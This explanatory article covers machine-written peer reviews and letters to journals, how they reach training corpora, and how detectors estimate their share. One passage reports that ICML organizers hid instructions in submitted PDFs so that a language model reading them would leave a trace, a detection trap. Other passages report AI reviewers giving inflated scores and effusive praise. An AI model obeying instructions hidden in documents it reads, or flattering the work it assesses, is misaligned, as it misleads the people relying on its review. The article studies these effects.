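# Machine-written scientific criticism in AI training data

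## What is corrective literature, and how does it reach a model's training data?

Corrective literature is writing that assesses, disputes or withdraws scientific claims. It consists of peer reviews, letters to journals, authors' replies, replications, expressions of concern and retraction notices. The papers that make the claims are the primary literature. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include both literatures. Until about 2023, people wrote nearly all scientific criticism. Language models now write a growing share of it, so a new model may learn how scientists criticize claims partly from text that older models wrote.

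### The kinds of criticism

In peer review, an editor asks a few researchers in the field to report a submitted paper's faults before it is published. Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) give typical complaints in *FIRSTPASS*, such as a biologist demanding controls for contamination or a chemist questioning the interpretation of a spectrum. Many journals keep these reports private. Two important exceptions for AI training are ICLR, a major machine-learning conference that posts its reviews on OpenReview, and the journal Nature Communications, which began publishing review files next to its papers in January 2016 and made the practice mandatory in November 2022. *Aspect-Based Sentiment Evolution and its Correlation with Review Rounds* (2026) draws on 41,373 of the Nature Communications files, for 11,063 papers from 2016 to 2020, about half of them in biology. All of those papers were accepted.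 Nature Communications does not release its rejected papers, so the criticism that led to their rejection is not public.

Once a paper is published, any reader can write a letter to the journal about it. A physician might point out that the two groups in a drug trial differed in age from the start. Journals often invite the original authors to respond, according to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. The authors might reply that the drug still works after adjusting for age. Longer letters are often called commentaries, and some journals also take comments on the article's web page.

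A replication takes more work because other researchers have to repeat the study. They might rerun a memory experiment with five times as many participants, for example, and report whether they find the same effect. The result is usually an ordinary research paper that goes through its own peer review.

Editors write the remaining two kinds, expressions of concern and retraction notices, or at least issue them under the journal's name. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out when each applies. An expression of concern is for a serious, credible doubt that nobody can yet settle, for example while a university is still investigating. A retraction notice withdraws the paper and calls for clear evidence, for instance that the authors made up their data. Small errors that leave the conclusions valid get a correction instead. At Cambridge University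 Press, a retraction follows an investigation, and the journal's editors usually make the decision.

### Who checks the critics

A research paper normally has to satisfy outside referees, often over several rounds, but criticism of that paper usually gets much less scrutiny. An editor reads a referee's report and the authors argue with it, but no second panel reviews the report.

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, read the submission guidelines of 330 leading journals in 22 fields and found that 207 accepted criticism of published papers in some form. The guidelines mentioned outside peer review, either as routine or at the editor's discretion, for 20% of the letter formats, 55% of the commentary formats and none of the web comments. These are stated policies from around 2020, and a journal may send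 letters to referees without saying so in its guidelines, so the share of letter formats that get outside review in practice is probably a little above 20%.

Individual policies vary more than the averages suggest. BMJ's *Rapid responses* describes the medical publisher's online comments as "moderated but not peer reviewed", although BMJ sends formal letters to referees. JMIR Publications usually skips peer review for letters but shows each one to the criticized paper's author. Demographic Research's *Submit a Letter* states, "We do not formally check letters for accuracy". *E. Correspondence*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, asks for somewhat more. Editors must make an effort to screen out inaccurate, rude or libellous comments, and authors have a duty to respond to substantial criticism.

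Letters are also short. The New England Journal of Medicine allowed 175 words at the time of Hardwicke's survey, and BMJ bars original data, tables and figures from its rapid responses. Within these limits, a critic can state that a calculation is wrong but can rarely show it. The letter alone often doesn't contain enough information for a reader, or a model trained on it, to determine whether the criticism is right.

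Published criticism is also rare. Hardwicke and colleagues randomly sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 in journals that accept criticism, and found a published critique for only 39 (1.9%).

### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a reader posts a rapid response under a drug trial published by BMJ, pointing out that one of its tables counts eleven patients twice. The response has no DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases rely on, and BMJ notes that outside databases do not index it. But the response is free to read online, so a web crawler can collect it without a DOI or a database entry.

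Most open training corpora start from the Common Crawl archive. Its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. The next steps are best documented for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published their whole procedure in *Olmo 3* (2025). They began with 104 Common Crawl archives, up to the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents.

A program first extracts the readable text from each page's code. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another recent model, describes choosing an extraction tool that removes more menus and boilerplate. This helps with most pages, but it can also remove the title of a trial that a page criticizes, because the title may appear only in a header or a link. The complaint about eleven patients can then enter the corpus without identifying the trial.

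The Olmo 3 developers then filtered out blocked sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, spam, and anything not in English. None of these filters tests whether a document is true. The filtering left 38.8 billion documents.

Removing duplicates cut the pool much further. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents. A search for near-copies, which kept the most recently crawled version in each group, left 9.8 billion, and a last pass to remove long strings of text that recur across documents left 9.7 billion. Keeping the most recent version could matter for corrections. A paper's page changes little when a retraction banner is added, so the two versions are near-copies and the later, corrected one would tend to be kept. But if the crawler then visited an uncorrected copy on another site, that copy would be kept instead.

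The developers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They didn't sort by format, so the rapid response and the trial it criticizes would probably end up in the same medical category, with no label to distinguish the criticism from the claim. The JoyAI-LLM Flash pipeline goes further and uses a model to score every document on several measures, including factual accuracy. That score is still one model's opinion of the text, and nobody checks the text against the original patient data.

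Criticism can also reach training data through the PDFs that journals publish. Olmo 3's crawler gathered 238 million academic PDFs, of which 108 million remained after cleaning, and their text makes up 13.6% of the final training mix. The crawler does not bypass paywalls, so a letter behind a subscription will be missing even when a free copy of the paper it criticises is present. In other cases, the letter is present and the paper is missing.

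### What next-token prediction rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, throughout the corpus. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

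Suppose a critic wrote "the table counts eleven patients twice", and the model has to predict the last word. If the model gives "twice" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the penalty falls to about 0.9. The penalty measures only how well the model predicts what the critic wrote, so it would fall by the same amount even if the critic had misread the table and every patient appeared in it only once.

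Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this in statistical terms. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text in its corpus, and real corpora contain errors and half-truths. Their main result is stronger than that, because it holds even for a corpus with no errors in it. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (a correction for the ratio of valid to false statements) − (a correction for poor calibration).

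A model's error rate is the share of its output that is false. Its misclassification rate is how often it would fail to tell valid statements from false ones in an even mixture of the two. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can rely only on having seen them, so it makes mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether a particular table counts eleven patients twice is much like a birthday in this respect. The 39 criticised articles in Hardwicke's sample drew 58 critiques, so a typical flaw gets perhaps one or two mentions. Applying the birthday result to criticism is an inference, though a fairly small one. In such cases the model produces what *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, describes as a fluent prediction that happens not to be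 true.

Training a model to predict text could still indirectly reward it for learning which criticisms are sound. If sound criticisms tended to draw corrections and unsound ones tended to draw rebuttals, a model that could tell them apart would better predict the rest of the exchange. The strength of this signal depends on how authors respond. In the sample of Hardwicke and colleagues, 44 of the 58 critiques received a reply, and in 41 of those replies the authors asserted that their original conclusions were unchanged. The replies are probably a poor guide to who was right, though it is possible that the conclusions did stand in all 41 cases. A model that predicted a denial every time would do well on these replies.

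### Reviews as direct teaching material

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen texts. Criticism can also enter a model at this stage, and much more directly. Researchers download peer reviews, pair each with its paper, and train a model to produce the review from the paper. The training is often still next-token prediction, but every example is now a criticism.

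Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, survey the collections used for this or closely related work. Two large recent ones are *Re2* (2025), which includes the exchanges between reviewers and authors, and *Gen-Review* (2025), which is mainly for comparing reviews that people submitted with reviews from language models.

| Collection | Year | Size | Where the reviews come from |
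|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead | 2018 | 14,700 paper drafts | ACL, NeurIPS and ICLR, three computer science conferences |
| MOPRD | 2022 | 6,578 papers | PeerJ, a journal covering biology, chemistry and computer science |
| Reviewer2 | 2024 | 27,000 papers, 99,000 reviews | Six machine-learning and language-processing venues |
| OpenReviewer | 2025 | 79,000 reviews | Expert reviewers |
| Review-5K | 2025 | 4,971 papers, over 16,000 comments | ICLR |
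| DeepReview-13K | 2025 | 13,000 structured reviews | OpenReview |
| Re² | 2025 | 14,830 submissions, 53,818 rebuttals and discussions | 24 conferences and 21 workshops |
| Gen-Review | 2025 | 32,652 papers, 124,615 reviews | ICLR |
| RMR-75K | 2026 | 75,500 links between review comments and rebuttals | ICLR |
| FIRSTPASS | 2026 | 3,668 records of two or more rounds | Nature Communications |

Computer science dominates the list. Singh and colleagues write that every earlier collection comes from that field alone, which overlooks MOPRD, but they are right about the imbalance. A model trained on these reviews will have seen many reviewers ask for another benchmark but very few question a chemical spectrum.

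Reviews can also be paired with the wrong version of a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) points out that ICLR does not keep the PDFs that reviewers originally read. Anyone who downloads a review and its paper later may get a revised paper that has error bars, along with a review that correctly criticized the original for lacking them. A model trained on enough such pairs could learn to make criticisms that don't apply to the paper it is reviewing. Re² avoids this problem by pairing its discussions with the initial submissions.

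The collections also generally don't record whether a criticism was right. FIRSTPASS records whether each review took two or more rounds, but a reviewer who is wrong can also prolong a review. Singh and colleagues are themselves wary of systems that imitate the style of reviews, and call their output "review-shaped text". Wu and colleagues likewise say that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure.

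### Authorship, correctness and checking

Whether a machine wrote a criticism, whether it is correct, and whether anyone checked it are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A language model might add up the rows of the table in the drug trial and correctly report eleven patients too many, while a professor might misread the same table in a sound trial and criticize it wrongly. ReviewCritique, a 2024 collection in the survey by Wu and colleagues, reflects this distinction. It covers 100 papers and labels deficient passages in reviews by people as well as in reviews by language models.

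Publishing rules sometimes address authorship separately from accuracy. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the guidelines now list undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that warrants retraction. A journal could retract a paper on that ground even if no one had found a mistake in it. Authorship is also hard to establish. *Gen-Review* calls its 124,615 reviews "human-submitted", a careful term because a person may submit a review that a model wrote.

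When a criticism has been checked, it also matters what the checker examined. A moderator who screens a comment for libel has not verified its factual claims, such as the number of patients in a study. An author who sees a letter criticizing their paper before publication knows the data best, but also has a strong incentive to find the letter mistaken. Even a thorough check can reach the wrong conclusion, and many correct comments are never checked.

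An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates only whether a language model wrote a text. A developer who used a perfect detector to filter the criticism in a corpus would delete the machine's correct comment about the eleven patients and keep the professor's mistake.

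## How much published criticism is now written by machines?

The clearest figures come from peer reviews at machine-learning conferences. By late 2025, language models were writing about a fifth of the reviews at one conference entirely and contributing to more than half. Machine writing is harder to measure in letters to journals. The main study of these letters counts how many people publish but doesn't test whether a person or a machine wrote them.

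### The malaria letter

In July 2025 Carlos Chaccour, a physician at the University of Navarra, and his colleagues published a malaria trial of ivermectin, a drug that can kill mosquitoes that bite people who have taken it, in The New England Journal of Medicine. The trial covered 84 clusters of people in coastal Kenya, with 28,932 eligible participants (Maier, 2026, *Letter Mills*). Malaria infections were 26% lower in the ivermectin group than in the comparison group.

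McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications* describes a letter that an editor showed Chaccour's team two days after publication. The letter, from a reader with "robust objections", accused Chaccour of overlooking an important paper that supposedly showed mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin. It also cited another paper as evidence that ivermectin does not control malaria. Chaccour had written both papers, and neither reached the conclusion the letter attributed to it.

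Chaccour and his co-author Matthew Rudd, a statistician, knew that language models make up references, and they suspected that one had written the letter. The journal did not publish it. According to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025), the letter's last author was a physician in Qatar who had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, in journals covering 58 topics.

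The team ran 81 of the physician's letters through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The letters averaged 80 on a 100-point scale of how likely AI use was. For comparison, the team tested 74 letters another prolific writer published in the late 2000s, and all scored zero. The physician had declared AI use in 13 of the 81 letters. This is fairly strong evidence about one author, but it doesn't show how many of the 81 letters were wrong, because the team checked the references only in the letter about their own trial.

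### Counting letters

In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues then looked at letters in general. They downloaded the records of every letter to the editor in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 in all. They picked out authors whose output had been in the bottom 5% from 2005 to 2022 and then jumped to the top 5% in 2023–2025, and called them "prolific debutantes".

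Science reports that nearly 8,000 authors fit this description. They made up 3% of the authors active in 2023–2025 but contributed nearly 23,000 letters, 22% of the total. Their letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 in The Lancet and 122 in The New England Journal of Medicine.

Some people start writing letters every year, and the 22% includes ordinary newcomers, such as a doctor who finished training in 2022, so it doesn't measure the share of letters that machines wrote. The team ran no detector on these letters because testing so many would have been too difficult. The debutantes averaged about three letters each over nearly three years (23,000 letters by 8,000 authors), or more if they often signed letters together, and three letters are no sign of a chatbot. The suspicious cases are among authors who published ten or more letters in their first year, the group that grew fastest.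 One writer went from no letters in 2023 to 234 in 2024.

The timing is better evidence than the 22%. Chaccour and colleagues found that the yearly number of letters peaked in 2013, 2020 and 2023. They attribute the first peak to a change in indexing and the second to the pandemic. The third came as chatbots became popular. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every author publishes the same number of letters and approaches 1 when a single author publishes nearly all of them. It rose sharply from 2023, though the average author's output rose only from 1.16 letters a year to 1.34 over two decades. So a small group suddenly began to write far more just when a tool for doing so became available, and AI is the obvious explanation. A good test would be to apply the same definition of a debutante to an earlier period, such as 2013 to 2015, and count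 how many ordinary turnover produces.

The total number of letters has grown much less than the debutantes' share. If 23,000 letters are 22% of the total, journals published about 105,000 in under three years, or roughly 38,000 a year, compared with an average of about 35,000 since 2005. Journals have limited room for letters, and Chaccour calls the result "a zero-sum ecosystem of editorial attention". In a training corpus, machine-written letters would then partly replace letters by people, which is worse than adding to them.

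Some letters do not criticize a paper. For example, the first warning that thalidomide caused birth defects was a 1961 letter to The Lancet. The share of machine-written text could therefore be higher or lower among letters that dispute a paper than among letters in general.

### What editors received

In *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025) describe a letter that PRiMER, a journal of primary-care education, received in the summer of 2025 about a paper it had published a few weeks earlier. The letter struck the editor in chief as unusually critical and incisive, but it mostly raised limitations that the paper had already acknowledged. The letter writers had stated that they used no generative AI. The editor ran the letter through three detectors, which estimated its AI content at 46% to 100%. The editors then looked up the letter writers' publication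 records and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across a wide range of fields and methods.

All three detectors indicated that AI had a part in the letter, but a result of 46% suggests the authors worked quite differently than a result of 100% does. The publication records are more persuasive evidence, and they were found without a detector.

Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and a detector of AI-written text flagged 21 of them. Seth Leopold, its editor in chief, told Science that the flagged letters tended not to raise useful questions and often pointed out limitations the paper had already mentioned. These figures count submissions, so the flagged share of published letters could be much lower.

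Other journals did publish such material. Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, reports that Neurosurgical Review retracted 129 letters and commentaries in early 2025 on suspicion that their authors had mass-produced them with undeclared AI. The journal had announced a temporary pause on letters in 2024.

### The ICLR 2026 analysis

Peer reviews are easier to study than letters because ICLR posts all of its reviews online. In November 2025 the researcher Graham Neubig received reviews that he found wordy and full of requests for unusual analyses. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a news story in Nature, reports that he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all of ICLR's papers and reviews for machine-written text. The chief executive of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector that Chaccour used, replied the next day.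 Pangram then screened 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers.

Pangram's detector sorted ICLR reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The company's own account, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), puts 15,899 reviews, or 21%, in the fully AI-generated category. More than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement, if only light editing.

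Pangram sells detectors, so it gains from finding a large problem and from appearing certain about it. But it also tested its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The detector wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. It classed none as fully AI-generated.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) also provides an academic estimate, using a separate detector. Shen and Wang trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and imitations they generated with the DeepSeek model, then applied it to samples from later years.

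| Year | ICLR reviews flagged | Nature Communications reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The 20% for ICLR looks close to Pangram's 21%, but the two figures may refer to different conferences. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 wrote in late 2024, a year before the reviews that Pangram tested were written. If Shen and Wang's years are conference years, the two detectors' results differ somewhat on how fast machine writing spread. Both still show that it was almost absent before ChatGPT and reached a large share within about three years. A training collection that stops at ICLR 2023 should contain almost no machine-written reviews, while one that includes ICLR 2026 contains about 16,000.

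Emi also reports that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. He concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since a model that only reworded a reviewer's opinion would not change the score. That doesn't quite follow, because lenient or less expert reviewers may be more likely to use AI. Earlier analyses even found that AI reviews gave lower scores, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post.

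### How detectors work, and where they go wrong

Many detectors rely on the tendency of language models to choose words to which they assign high probability. A second model that reads the text will tend to assign those words high probability too, so the penalty from pretraining, −ln *p* for each token, will be low. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty. A text with an average penalty of 2 has a perplexity of about 7, and one with an average penalty of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. Lower perplexity makes machine authorship more likely, but plain, conventional human prose can also score low.

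Another kind of detector, such as Shen and Wang's, learns from labelled examples of human and machine text. Their classifier made no mistakes on the 2021 ICLR reviews, but it had trained on those reviews. All of its machine examples came from one model and one prompt, so it may miss reviews written by ChatGPT or Gemini.

Anyone can ask a language model to review a paper, so a peer review can also be compared with machine-written reviews of the same paper. *PEERREVEAL* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) splits a review into its judgements, suggestions and questions, and compares these with the points in three machine-written reviews. Making much the same points as those reviews is stronger grounds for suspicion than merely sounding like them. The detector tries to distinguish human reviews, human reviews that AI has rewritten, and reviews that AI wrote from scratch.

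The detector struggles with unfamiliar cases. The researchers built a hard test by searching for ways to produce reviews that detectors miss. With ordinary training, their detector scored 48% on the machine-learning part of the test, compared with 34% for an earlier detector and about 33% for guessing. After training on deliberately difficult examples from three fields, the new detector scored 82% on the full test. The test reviews were selected to be difficult, and real reviewers may make less effort to vary their methods.

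Detectors have the most trouble with edited text. In *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, Matsubara (2025) tested five detectors on one human-written letter. All five scored it at 0%, both in its original form and after ChatGPT had corrected only grave errors. When told simply to edit the letter, ChatGPT rewrote it so heavily that the scores rose to between 89% and 100%. Two detectors scored that version higher than a letter ChatGPT had generated from scratch, 89% against 60%. The experiment was tiny, with one letter and one run for each condition. But a journal relying on the scores would have treated the rewritten letter as machine criticism, even though a person had thought of its point.

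Larger studies have had similar results. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often classed human reviews as machine-written after a language model had polished them. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk*, studied the same problem in dermatology manuscripts, especially those by non-native English speakers. Machine translation probably has a similar effect, because a chatbot that translates a reviewer's Korean text chooses every English word used to express the reviewer's points.

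### What false positives do to an estimate

The share of reviews that a detector flags mixes correct and false flags:

share flagged = (machine-written share × detection rate) + (human-written share × false-positive rate)

Shen and Wang's detector flagged 8 of the 460 reviews (1.7%) in the Nature Communications sample for 2024. If the detector caught every machine-written review but also flagged 1% of human ones, four or five of those eight flags would probably be false, and the estimate would fall to about 0.7%.

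In the 2025 sample, the detector flagged 50 of 406, or 12.3%. The same 1% error rate would produce at most about four false flags, lowering the estimate only to 11.4%. A small false-positive rate can badly distort an estimate when machine writing is rare, but it matters much less when such writing is common. The detector's real error rate on unaided writing also seems to be well below 1%, as it flagged only one of the 635 Nature Communications reviews from 2022 and 2023.

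Using a detector to accuse individual reviewers is riskier than using it to estimate how many reviews are machine-written. Pangram classified about 60,000 of the ICLR 2026 reviews as not fully machine-written. If its detector wrongly flags one review in 10,000, as the company says, it would wrongly flag about six reviews in a group that size, and at an error rate of 1% it would wrongly flag about 600.

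Both error rates, however, describe text that people wrote without help, so they don't measure how many of the reviews in the 21% were drafted by people and then rewritten by a chatbot. By 2025 many reviewers were drafting their own comments and asking a chatbot to improve them. If chatbots heavily rewrote 10% of all reviews in this way, and the detector classed half of those as fully AI-generated, those misclassified reviews would account for 5 of the 21 percentage points, and the share of reviews whose criticisms also came from a machine would be 16%. The size of this correction at ICLR is unknown. Shen and Wang expect their figures to understate AI assistance in general, because a detector of wholly machine-written reviews misses lighter help.

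### Three measures of the same conference

The most informative data from 2026 come from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, which received 24,661 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run with the conference's organizers. Some reviewers had to avoid language models entirely. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. The organizers randomly assigned these rules to a subset of papers and reviewers.

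Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews under the complete ban as human-written, so nearly half showed some sign of AI. Under the looser rule, it classed 37.0% as human-written. In an anonymous survey answered by 1,486 reviewers and more senior committee members, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Under the looser rule, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule did not allow.

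The organizers also hid instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers, so that a language model reading the file would leave a recognizable trace in its review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that this method identified about 1% of all reviews as violating the ban.

The three results differ partly because they measure different things. The trap catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and leave the trace in the review, so its 1% is a minimum. The survey's 22.5% depends on reviewers' honesty and on who chose to answer. Pangram's 48% includes light editing, and the ban exempted inadvertent use of AI in ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. The true rate of deliberate use under the ban probably lies between the trap's figure and Pangram's, perhaps close to the survey's.

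The experiment is also relevant to Emi's finding about scores. Average scores were almost identical under the two rules, at 3.31 and 3.32, although reviews under the looser rule were at least 5.5% longer. This suggests that the kind of help the looser rule encouraged doesn't make reviewers more generous. It is weaker evidence about reviews that a machine wrote outright, which both rules forbade. The share of human-written reviews also differed by only 15 percentage points between the two rules, so any effect of AI on scores would appear in the averages at about a seventh of its size.

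There is less data outside computer science. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* cites a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI in peer review. In management research, Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 8,000 reviews at the journal Organization Science, up to February 2026. The researchers suspect that a surge of low-quality submissions has strained volunteer reviewers, and that this partly explains the high share of reviews with AI text.

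### Is criticism more affected than research papers?

The ICLR analysis suggests that reviews are more often machine-written than papers. Pangram classed 21% of reviews as fully machine-written but only 1% of papers, according to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. These figures exaggerate the gap. Pangram used different versions of its detector for the two, and a long paper has many more passages in which a person's writing can show. It is fairer to compare the 21% with the 9% of papers in which more than half the text was machine-written, and the share for reviews is still more than twice as high.

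In biomedicine, the answer depends on how much machine help counts. Richard She ran Pangram on research articles from 13 major journals and found at least one machine-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025 (*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*). Holzwarth and colleagues looked for shifts in word frequency and found signs of AI-assisted writing or editing in 77% of open-access papers from the same year, rising to 89% by December (summarized in Monnerat, 2026, *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*). Their method picks up a corrected sentence as well as a machine-written discussion section. The signs were more common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, at 72% against 37% elsewhere, which fits with a good deal of language editing.

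| Texts | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 reviews | Fully machine-written | 21% | Emi |
| ICLR 2026 papers | More than half machine-written | 9% | Emi |
| Nature Communications reviews, 2025 | Classed as machine-written | 12.3% | Shen and Wang |
| Articles in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | At least one machine-written passage | 12.4% | Richard She |
| ICML 2026 reviews, AI banned | Any AI involvement | 47.8% | Kim and colleagues |
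| ICML 2026 reviews, limited AI allowed | Any AI involvement | 63.0% | Kim and colleagues |
| Open-access biomedical papers, 2025 | Any AI-assisted writing or editing | 77% | Holzwarth and colleagues, in Monnerat |

Reviews thus seem more likely than papers to be written entirely by machine, while light assistance is common in both. This is plausible because reviews are usually anonymous and due soon, while papers need data and carry their authors' names. ICLR 2026 reviewers had two weeks to review an average of five papers, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

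The only detector estimates for letters come from small samples, such as the Qatari physician's. There appear to be no comparable figures for authors' replies, replications, expressions of concern or retraction notices. This gap matters most for retraction notices, which carry more authority than any other kind of criticism.

### What conferences and journals have done

Conferences differ in what they allow. NeurIPS 2025 and FAccT 2025 prohibited the use of language models for the core tasks of reviewing, while AAAI 2026 supplied official machine-written reviews alongside the human ones. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who received these comments, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. A review revised this way has a human author but partly machine-made content,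 and the conference's rules allow it.

For 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it wrote. After the complaints in November 2025, the organizers ran two detectors on all reviews. They then told area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely machine-written (ICLR, 2026). The area chairs could weigh this when judging a review's quality. The organizers called the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect" and did not want to punish reviewers who had made sound judgements but used AI for wording.

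If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human reviews and their mistakes are independent, requiring them to agree reduces wrong flags to 1 in 10,000 human reviews. Polished human text probably triggers both detectors, so the real benefit is smaller. ICLR's account doesn't mention labeling the flagged reviews, so anyone who downloads them for training would have to run a detector again.

ICML was harsher. When its trap caught reviewers breaking the ban they had agreed to, it rejected their own submissions without review. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of the total.

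Journals have mostly relied on declarations, such as the one PRiMER's correspondents signed. Pandey proposes that submission systems flag anyone who publishes ten or more letters a year and that journals print each critical letter with the original authors' reply. He warns that the count should only prompt a closer look, because statisticians and trainees can have good reasons to write many letters.

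Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research checks the content instead. When a detector flags a letter, the editors ask its author for a verifiable quotation from each cited source that supports the claim. This takes time at a small journal, but an honest author who used a chatbot for grammar can pass easily. The malaria letter could not have passed, because neither of Chaccour's papers contained the finding that the letter attributed to it.

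## How does machine-written criticism differ, and what happens when models train on it?

When language models review the same papers as people, they tend to avoid low scores, write less about clarity, and repeat one another's points more often. In the one direct experiment on training with machine-written reviews, the trained model became more repetitive and gave fewer low scores. No study has yet shown whether such a model also stops raising correct but unusual objections.

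### Scores and praise

The largest comparison, *Gen-Review*, simulates an "honest-but-lazy" ICLR reviewer who uploads a paper to a free website and asks for a review. It sent the papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025 to ChatPDF, a service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. The three prompts differed only in whether they asked for a positive review, a negative review or simply a review. This produced 81,850 machine reviews to compare with the human ones.

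About 27,000 of these reviews came from the neutral prompt. Only 35 gave a score of 5, just below the acceptance threshold, and nearly all the rest scored the paper above it. The most common score was 8, a clear accept, although ICLR rejects most submissions. With the negative prompt, every review recommended rejection, usually with a score of 4. One word in the prompt could therefore decide the verdict, and anyone who finds such a review in a corpus can't see which word the reviewer used.

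In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried harder to get strict scores. They had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. For each possible score, they gave the model an example paper on which all the human reviewers had agreed, and told it to award that score only to papers better than the example. The model still gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers.

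The gap came mainly from weak papers. The model scored ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than human reviewers did when the human average was 3.5, but 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5. It gave 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers at least a 5, which the researchers treated as the threshold for acceptance. That threshold is lenient, and many of these papers probably met it on their human scores too.

The prompt affected the scores here as well. Without the example papers, the share of 8s at ICLR rose from 50% to 66%. When Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as the most critical member of the committee, the share of 8s fell to 7%, and 73% of papers got a 6.

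Not all newer models give such high scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares models from three companies with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Google's Gemini gave relatively high scores even to some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones much as the human reviewers did, but scored the best papers lower. All three used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of machine reviewing, reports that GPT-5's scores agreed with human panels about as well as the panel members' scores agreed with each other.

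DeepSeek-V3.2, on the other hand, rated papers 1.46 points above the human average in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026). Its ratings differed from a human reviewer's by 1.83 points on average, while two human reviewers differed by 1.40. How generous machine scores are therefore depends a good deal on the model and the prompt. Their narrow range is a more consistent finding than their generosity.

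The wording varies just as much. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama (94%), 21 of 50 by Alibaba's Qwen (42%) and 16 of 50 by OpenAI's GPT (32%), compared with 44 of 192 human reviews (23%).

### What the reviews discuss

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into eight themes. These are the themes where people and GPT-5-mini differed most:

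| Theme | Human reviews | GPT-5-mini reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: novel study design | 29% | 17% |
| Strength: rigorous experiments | 29% | 40% |
| Strength: clear presentation | 15% | 5% |
| Weakness: unclear presentation | 24% | 5% |
| Weakness: technical implementation | 24% | 31% |
| Weakness: theoretical analysis | 16% | 19% |

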